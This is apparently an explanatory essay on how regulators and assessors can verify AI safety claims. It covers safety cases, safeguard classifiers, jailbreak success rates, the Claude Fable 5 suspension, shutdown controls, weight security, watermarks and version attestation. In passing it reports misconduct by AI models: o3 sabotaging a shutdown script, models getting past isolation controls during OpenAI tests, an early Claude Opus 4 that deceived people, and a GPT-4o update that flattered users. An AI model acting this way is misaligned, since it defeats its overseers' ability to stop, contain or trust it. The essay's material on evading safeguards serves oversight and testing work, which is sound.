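In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the physical world is too complicated and our knowledge of its current state too poor for those symbols to capture the threats that matter. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesizer will never make a dangerous virus, engineers would need a formal definition of a dangerous virus, but biologists cannot reliably tell from a genetic sequence how dangerous a virus would be. Defenders of formal verification can reply that a specification may be cautious, for instance by allowing only sequences that biologists already know to be harmless. That could work for the synthesizer, but a chatbot limited to approved statements would lose most of its value.

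Writing the proofs used to be another obstacle. The 2009 proof for seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

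A rule-maker can now more realistically require proofs about the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that decides which files an AI agent may open. But Dickson's objection still applies. Mathematicians had agreed on what the theorem stated before the agents began, and nobody has a comparable formal statement of "gives no usable help with a biological weapon". If a drafter writes a poor one, a computer may correctly prove that a dangerous system satisfies it.

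### Red lines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wants governments to set red lines that no AI system may cross, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists make biological weapons. Before release, a developer would have to prove, or show with very high confidence, that its system will not do these things.

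The proposal is attractive because few people would defend a system that crossed such lines. It also doesn't require officials to predict how a model might fail, because the developer carries the burden of proof. Russell compares this with nuclear power and aviation, where a company can't operate a design unless it can explain why the design is safe.

Since no developer can yet supply such a proof for a frontier model, the rule would amount to a ban, and Russell largely accepts this. He thinks developers should build AI that is safe by design, instead of building powerful systems they don't understand and then trying to make them safe. Someone who thinks the benefits of current models outweigh their risks will think a ban gives up too much.

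Compliance is also easier to prove for some lines than for others. To stop a hosted model from copying itself, a developer could try to prove that the surrounding software never gives the model access to its own weights. The proof would still assume that the hardware works and that no employee leaks the weights. "Breaking into" a computer is harder to define, because security firms do it with the owner's permission, and the same command may be legal on one machine and criminal on another. Whether an answer helps a terrorist depends on what the terrorist already knows. A drafter could therefore reserve "never" for actions that ordinary software can block, and define limits on what the model says by a failure rate or by the budget an attacker would need to get past them.

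### How an assessor attacks a safety case

Sampling leaves gaps and proofs cover only parts of a system, so a developer may combine the two methods in a safety case. The top-level claim should identify the model version, the form of release, the harm and the period covered. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a proof or an inspection. The developer must also argue that the smaller claims together establish the top-level claim.

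In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The model may be unable to cause one, outside controls may prevent it, the model may be trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could, or a credible AI adviser may judge it safe. An assessor should find out early which of these the case relies on, because each needs different evidence. For example, a test of ability does little to show that a model is trustworthy.

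Here is part of an invented case for a hosted model. The top-level claim is that, for the next six months, the service will not give criminals usable help attacking a hospital.

| Developer's claim | Evidence | How an assessor could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses such requests | No failures in 3,000 tests | Ask how many tests the model recognised, then let skilled attackers adapt their requests |
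| A classifier catches requests that the model fails to refuse | High score on a random sample | Test it on the requests that got past the model, because both may miss the same ones |
| Later changes will not weaken these results | A policy of retesting after major updates | Find a change that the policy treats as minor, such as a new tool, and repeat the tests |
| There is no other route to the harm | A list of hazards from an internal workshop | Have outside experts write their own list before they see the developer's |

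The last claim may be the most productive one to attack, because a developer can test only for hazards it has listed. The assessor should also ask what result would have led the developer to withdraw each claim, because if no result would have, the test could not have changed the conclusion.

Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If a case depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77% (0.95⁵). These probabilities will usually be rough judgments, but writing them down at least stops a developer from describing a chain of fairly likely claims as nearly certain.

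Assessors have missed much plainer problems than these. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The companies and officials involved had treated its safety case as complete, although more than 40% of the hazards listed in it were still open. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review later found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for decades.

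## Checking whether a required safeguard is present and works

Many safety cases rely on a safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or a switch that stops the model, and a rule can also require one directly. An official can then check for presence, meaning the safeguard exists and is switched on; for performance, meaning it meets its specification, such as blocking a stated share of harmful requests; and for sufficiency, meaning it prevents the harm that led someone to require it.

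A safeguard can be present without being sufficient. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An inspector visiting just before the tests could have confirmed that the controls existed.

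The table applies the three checks to six mechanisms. The pass marks are invented, except for the 35 seconds, which is OpenAI's figure.

| Mechanism | Presence: what to inspect | Performance: test and pass mark | Sufficiency: what could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifier | Every route to the model passes through it | Misses at most 1% of a sealed set of attacks; blocks at most 0.5% of harmless requests | An attacker finds a wording unlike any in the set |
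| Shutdown control | Every running copy of the model is on its register | Output stops within 35 seconds in each of 100 unannounced drills | Nobody notices the problem in time |
| Protection of the weights | Encryption, access logs, approval by two people | A hired team with one employee's password fails to remove a decoy file in six weeks | A state spends years on the attempt |
| Identity checks | No account reaches the model without one | At most one of 200 false applications succeeds | A genuine customer resells access |
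| Watermark | The service adds it to every output | The detector finds 95% of marked 300-word passages, with at most one false alarm in 100,000 | Somebody rewrites the text or uses another model |
| Resistance to retraining | Records of the training steps meant to provide it | The model stays below the capability threshold after outsiders spend $100,000 on retraining it | Better methods appear later |

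Whether a safeguard is present is the easiest thing to check because it depends only on the developer's own systems, which an inspector can examine. A measurement of how well the safeguard works also depends on how closely the test resembles real use. Whether the safeguard is sufficient depends on attackers the inspector has no access to and on tools that may not exist yet.

Many published commitments are too vague for anyone to check even whether the required safeguard is present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that outsiders often cannot determine whether a developer has kept its promises. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced the Safeguards Report, a better document in which the company describes how it will design safeguards and verify that they work.

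### Misses and false alarms

A safeguard classifier scores how likely each request or answer is to be harmful, and the service blocks anything above a cutoff. To check that the classifier is present, an inspector can agree with the developer on a harmless phrase that the classifier must always block. The inspector then sends the phrase through every route to the model, including the app, the API and any cloud company that resells access. Antivirus firms use a harmless standard file in the same way.

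A performance check needs to measure both the share of harmful requests the classifier misses and the share of harmless requests it blocks. A developer can reduce the misses by lowering the cutoff for blocking, but the classifier will then block more harmless requests. Suppose a coding service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it stops 990 harmful requests and about 200,000 harmless ones. A condition that limited only the misses would encourage developers to block most security work, including fixing software.

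Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that covers both kinds of error. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether a model still refuses under common adversarial techniques. An index helps customers choose between models, but a release condition should set a separate limit for each error, because a good score on one could hide a poor score on the other.

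Testers can also measure how much an attack costs. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research group, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar figure is a useful pass mark because officials can compare it with what a criminal gang could afford. The measured cost is only an upper limit, since a more skilled attacker might have needed to spend less.

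FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that developers already run in production. Developers would struggle to argue that this standard is impractical, but those defences may not be enough for the most capable models.

### A hundred attempts at a 1% chance

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In its November 2026 reports, the chance for attempts to get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

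If a safeguard misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. At Astra's 1.4%, it would be about 76%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. If an attacker sends the same request 100 times, they may get the same refusal every time, and the overall chance of success could stay near 1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. If the chance of success per attempt started at 1% and doubled after every 25 attempts, the attacker would succeed within 100 attempts about 98% of the time.

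A second filter that catches 90% of what the first one misses reduces an attacker's chance of success to 0.1% per attempt and about 10% over 100 attempts. This assumes that the filters don't overlook the same requests. Monitoring also helps, by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success before losing the account, even with only the first filter. With both filters and the limit, the chance is about 1%.

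The attacker can open more accounts, so the last figure depends on how hard that is. Testers should therefore attack the complete service, with all its layers running, and adapt their attacks as they go. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would probably underestimate the overall miss rate.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

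Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before release. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the release, though no law required its consent. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that the government had not objected.

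On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

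On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Late that afternoon, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that the government was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said it had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

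Anthropic objected that this was a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every company. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

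Several outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Export control specialists also questioned whether the law covered a model that people use remotely.

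Anthropic is right that no developer could meet a standard of zero jailbreaks. But it had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held that model back from wide release, so officials had some reason to take a gap in Fable 5's safeguards more seriously than a gap in a weaker model's. Nobody had settled before the release what kind of jailbreak would justify a suspension, so neither side could point to an agreed standard.

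### How Fable 5 returned, and what testers had verified

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

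The fix increased false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak reaches only low-risk behaviour. It had already made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the new classifier blocks even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users usually still get an answer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate from it how much ordinary work the fix disrupted.

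| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The new safeguards exist | Anthropic deployed them and CAISI tested them | Little |
| They block the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's figure | The number of trials and how far testers varied the technique |
| The technique gave no ability beyond that of weaker models | Anthropic got the same exploit demonstration from every other model it tried, including eight it named | Published tests that others can repeat |
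| The safeguards have no universal jailbreak | None found by the end of June | Proof, which testing cannot supply |
| Foreign military users are less likely to benefit | The Commerce Department's own evaluation | A public criterion or result |

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their opinion does not explain why the government suspended the model with the old safeguards and allowed it back with the new ones. Assessing both sets against a stated miss rate could have shown whether the difference mattered.

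The figure of over 99% covers a single technique. It is compatible with a 1% miss rate, which would give the 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic says the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. That may well be true, but it is a claim about whether the safeguard is sufficient, and the announcement includes no test results for it.

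The classifier also addressed the government's stated concern only indirectly. It screens requests regardless of who makes them, so it could limit what a foreign intelligence service would gain from Fable 5 but would not keep the service out. Lutnick nevertheless attributed the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

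The decision to lift the controls rested partly on promises. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to report malicious activity to the government. In a letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. No test before the model's return could have verified that Anthropic would keep these promises.

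Four weeks after Fable 5 came back, FAR.AI published a result that is better evidence than anything in the announcement, because an outside group attacked four companies' models under the same conditions.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a severity scale, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

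| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

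By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity.

The June proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores. If each criterion gets one to five points and the developer adds them up, a jailbreak that gives experts a great deal of help but is narrow, laborious and obscure would score 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, the same as one that scores two on everything. A determined state could do far more damage with the first. A drafter could avoid treating the two alike by requiring action whenever capability gain alone reaches a set level.

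Two of the scores can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Discoverability can go from low to high as soon as someone posts the technique. Capability gain falls as freely available models improve, even though the jailbreak helps an attacker as much as before. A severity score therefore needs a date and a named set of comparison models.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar system for rating jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it with the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. A shared scale would make it possible to write a release condition such as "no known jailbreak above level three remains unfixed", and to agree in advance when a government may suspend a model. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the score, or at least be able to challenge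 it.

### Shutdown controls and the 35-second halt

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it didn't specify how many seconds the shutdown could take. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down.

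An inspector can check that the safeguard is present by comparing Control Room's register with a separate record, such as a log of which chips are busy. The safeguard doesn't cover a chip that is running a model but isn't on the register. To test performance, the inspector orders halts without warning, at both busy and quiet times, and records the slowest. The inspector should also disconnect Control Room and confirm that the models stop. The inspector doesn't have to judge what a model might do, so this condition is one of the easiest in AI safety to verify.

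Sufficiency is harder to check because the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule, adopted by OpenAI in August, that gives staff 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false before the company halts the process. If staff used all 30 minutes, a model taking two actions a second would take about 3,670 actions between the alert and the halt, only 70 of them in the last 35 seconds. A drafter should limit the whole period from the first sign of trouble to the halt.

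Automatic stops avoid the delay of waiting for a person. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's training jobs stop without human intervention if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Such a rule can cover only events that somebody has thought to define.

Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done, so a program it started on another company's computer will keep running. The model must also be unable to interfere with the off switch. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI agents, gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown script, which was on the computer it was controlling, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. An inspector should ask which files and accounts a model can reach, and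 confirm that the switch isn't among them.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. A release condition would have to apply the same tests to the service the public uses, where stopping the model also cuts off customers. Staff may hesitate longer to stop it there, so the drills should include the people who would make that decision.

### Protection of the weights

A model's classifiers, shutdown control and identity checks depend on weight security, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. The threat may come from the model itself as well as from outsiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the controls for blocking harmful actions by models that the company's own staff use.

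Presence is again simple to check from access records and encryption settings. To specify how strong the security must be, a drafter can use a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its five levels range from resisting amateurs to resisting the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Requiring the third level, rather than "appropriate security", makes clear which attackers the rule covers, in this case criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

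One measurable control is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. If the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief needs at least 11.6 days to copy it, and the security team has that long to notice. An inspector can test the limit by trying to send a large file of random numbers through every connection. This estimate holds only if the thief can't compress the weights much or physically remove a disk.

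To test the whole system, the developer can hire a team to try to steal a decoy file that is the same size as the model and has the same protection. The team should start with one employee's password, because attackers often obtain one by deception. If the team fails, that is decent evidence that the system would stop criminals with similar resources, but weak evidence that it would stop an intelligence agency, which can recruit staff, tamper with equipment before delivery and wait for years.

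The details could help attackers, so an official with clearance could read the full report and publish only the level tested, how long the attempt lasted and whether it failed.

### Identity checks on users

A rule can affect more people than it targets if it depends on a mechanism the developer hasn't built. The Fable 5 order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't identify them, so Americans lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

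A drafter should first decide what the check has to establish. A bank card shows that somebody can pay, an internet address gives a rough location, and a passport shows nationality, but none of these establishes what the person intends to do. Vetting a small group of known organisations gives much better evidence. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small vetted group at the government's request, as Thomas and colleagues reported.

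To test how well an identity check works, outsiders apply for accounts with forged, borrowed and computer-generated documents. If none of 200 applications succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. The test should also count how many genuine applicants the system rejects, because some people have no passport or have names that differ between documents.

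Even a perfect check at sign-up can't stop customers from lending their accounts or thieves from stealing them. This is close to the "diversion" that worried the Commerce Department. Repeated checks and monitoring for unusual use can reduce the risk, but they require the developer to collect more personal data. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that this hurts its relations with customers.

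### Watermarks and provenance marks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that a detector can find. A provenance mark is a signed record, attached to a file, of which tool made it. Both are meant to help people recognise AI-generated material. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) lists provenance techniques among the company's safeguards, and Anthropic has published an explanation of a text watermark in Claude.

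One common text watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the first half. A detector with the key counts how many words came from that half. In ordinary text of *T* words, the expected number is T/2 with a standard deviation of √T/2. If a 200-word passage has 130 such words, it is

(130 − 100) ÷ (√200 ÷ 2) ≈ 4.2

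standard deviations above what chance would produce. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high, so the performance check can have a precise pass mark.

Watermarking text doesn't have to make it worse. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Google DeepMind researchers reported a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users' ratings showed no loss of quality from the watermark.

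But if someone rewords the passage and the count falls to 110, the score drops to 1.4, which ordinary text reaches about one time in 12. Short passages are hard to detect for the same reason. A provenance record is easier to remove, because a screenshot of a picture doesn't include it. A missing mark therefore proves very little, and the people most intent on deceiving others are the most likely to remove marks. A watermark requirement is more effective against careless copying, such as AI-written text that ends up in another model's training data, than against a propaganda campaign.

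### Why open weights undo most of these mechanisms

Nearly all these safeguards run on the developer's own computers, so they don't come with a downloaded model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that licence terms do little to help, citing allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

Safeguards that the developer trains into the weights come with the download, but retraining can remove them at little cost. Özcan and colleagues also describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for other work, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. A condition that requires testing only the published version would miss both problems.

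Researchers have tried to make models that resist retraining. A report from the Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches: removing dangerous material from the training data and making a trained model unlearn it. Outside testers can check whether a model resists by retraining copies of it, as OpenAI did in its own tests of gpt-oss. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two published defences and found that small changes to the retraining procedure could defeat them, so the release condition should fix the testers' budget but let them choose their methods.

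Removing material before training has done better. In a 2025 study called *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still showed substantial resistance after retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. By the formula for training compute, that much retraining takes about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

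A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is in use 40% of the time could do this in under nine hours. The result improves on earlier defences, but many attackers could obtain far more computing power than that. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents might not need to retrain them.

Özcan and colleagues see large benefits in open models, particularly for research. They propose deciding how open each release should be based on evidence that its risks can be controlled. For a model with open weights, that evidence has to come mainly from testing what the model can do after skilled people have tried to remove its safeguards.

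## Testing the version that will be released, with enough access and time

A test result describes the version tested, which may differ from the version released. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. A note in the announcement disclosed that Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena later added the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd.

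Safety tests can have the same weakness. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether early versions could act autonomously, but it did not have access to the final one. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Testing an early version can also make the released model look worse than it is. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so readily, and Anthropic changed the model before release.

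Government testers also work on unfinished versions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of their safeguard classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. Early testing is useful because it allows such repairs, but someone still has to test the repaired classifiers.

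### What has to stay the same

The weights are only part of what the public uses. For a test result to count towards release, the developer should file a record of everything listed below and release that same combination.

| Part | What to record | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the file | Add an ability or remove a refusal |
| System prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) | Full text | Change what the model is willing to say |
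| Tools and harness | Each tool and its permissions | Raise ability |
| Safeguards | Classifier version and cutoff | Let more harmful requests through |
| Compression | Bits used to store each weight | Bring back suppressed knowledge |
| Reasoning budget (how much the model may think before it answers) | Maximum length | Raise or lower ability |
| Serving software | Version and settings | Corrupt or misdirect answers |

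In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The company blamed instructions that had been live for 16 hours in the software around the model, not the underlying model itself. Testing the weights alone would therefore not have caught the problem.

Compression can unintentionally undo a safeguard. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after machine unlearning, which is meant to remove specific knowledge. With some unlearning methods, the models retained on average 21% of that knowledge at full precision, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight. A tester who used only the full-precision version could therefore pass a model whose released version would fail.

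The software that serves a model can also affect its answers. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Tests of ability should use a version that doesn't refuse, but that version usually has different weights from the released model, so their hashes won't match. The developer can file both hashes and a record of the training steps that separate the two versions. Testers can then run both on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, where refusals don't affect the results. If the version without refusals does clearly worse, its results are not a reliable measure of what the released model can do.

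### Tying a result to a version

The easiest way to check that the released model file is the one that was tested is to compare their hashes. A hash is a string computed from a file, usually 64 characters long however large the file is. For a model that takes up a trillion bytes, a computer that reads a billion bytes a second needs about 17 minutes to produce one. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can publish it. The developer can also hash the other parts of the record, then hash the list of hashes, so that one string covers the complete service. Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not that the company's servers are using that file to answer the public.

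Secure hardware can close much of this gap through a process called attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When a program starts in the chip's protected area, the chip computes a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs a report containing that hash.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with the one the developer filed.

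If the loaded program also hashes the weights and signs each output, a tester can confirm that an answer came from a particular model. The same setup can keep the weights secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this setup and used it to run standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model.

A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips found that protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. But in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys behind Intel's signed reports using less than $1,000 of equipment, and could use them to undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips too. That is a serious weakness here, because the developer or its cloud supplier houses the servers, and the signature is supposed to check the developer's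 claims. Inspectors could seal the machines or visit without notice, but the method would then depend on those physical checks as well as on cryptography.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. Unlike a secure enclave, it doesn't depend on trusting a chip. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) judge that both kinds of privacy-preserving tool probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at once.

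The third method needs no cooperation from the developer once the service is public. Testers send the same questions to the live service and to a reference model, and check whether the answers follow the same pattern. Identical models don't always give identical answers, because the service picks words partly at random, so the testers have to compare frequencies. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a borderline question 50% of the time and a compressed version does so 60% of the time. To detect that difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the testers need this many answers from each:

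n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

Testing a model with many questions at once is more efficient than asking one at a time. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from the answers produced by the weights Meta had published.

Substitution is much harder to catch when it is partial. If the service sends only one request in 100 to the compressed version, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 0.1, and the testers need almost four million answers from each side to detect it. A service could also recognise the testers' accounts and treat them differently. A match on ordinary questions doesn't rule out a change that affects only rare ones.

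For a closed model, only the developer has the reference weights. Testers can work around this by saving several thousand of the model's answers during the pre-release test and comparing them with answers from the live service.

| Method | What it proves | What it misses | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Which file the service uses | Minutes of computing | Routine |
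| Attestation | A given program and model produced an output | Tampering by someone with the hardware | Small slowdown; much engineering | Chips on sale; AI audits at prototype stage |
| Statistical comparison | The service differs detectably from the reference | Rare or targeted differences | Thousands of requests | Works now on ordinary services |

A drafter could already require the hash and the saved answers, and require that the released model be checked against them on release day and at random intervals afterwards, much as car regulators check conformity of production. Attestation is worth adding where a developer can offer it, but it is too new to be the only proof.

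### When a change calls for a new test

Developers update hosted models often, and requiring a full set of tests for every update would either stop the updates or turn the tests into a formality. Laws therefore try to require new tests only for significant changes.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples are a new feature, a new option for customers to retrain the model, and publication of the weights. The definition is close to circular, since a developer has to decide whether a change needs an assessment to find out whether it counts. The definition also refers only to changes in deployment, so it is unclear whether retraining the weights behind an unchanged service would count as a modification,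 a new model or neither. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is easy to check, but it has little to do with safety. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

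Small updates by the original developer can also have large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse poor decisions. The company's automated tests had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

A better trigger is the kind of change, because each kind threatens different results:

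- After any further training, repeat the behaviour tests and a short set of ability tests.
- After a change to the system prompt or a classifier, repeat the behaviour tests and the attacks on the safeguards.
- After adding a tool, a longer memory or a larger reasoning budget, repeat the ability tests.
- After new compression or serving software, run the statistical comparison, then repeat a sample of the behaviour tests on whatever the change might have weakened.
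- Before publishing the weights, repeat everything and add tests on retrained copies.

Each new version should also be compared with the last *fully tested* version, not the one before it. Otherwise, if a rule lets each update raise a danger score by two points without a full test, ten updates could raise it by 20 points, twice the allowance for hidden ability in the earlier hospital example.

### What testers get to see, and for how long

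External testers usually get much less access than the developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Send requests and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
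| 2: grey-box | Also see the probability of each word and retrain the model on their own data | A significant jump in ability |
| 3: white-box | Also read and alter the model's internal activity, and examine its classifiers directly | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

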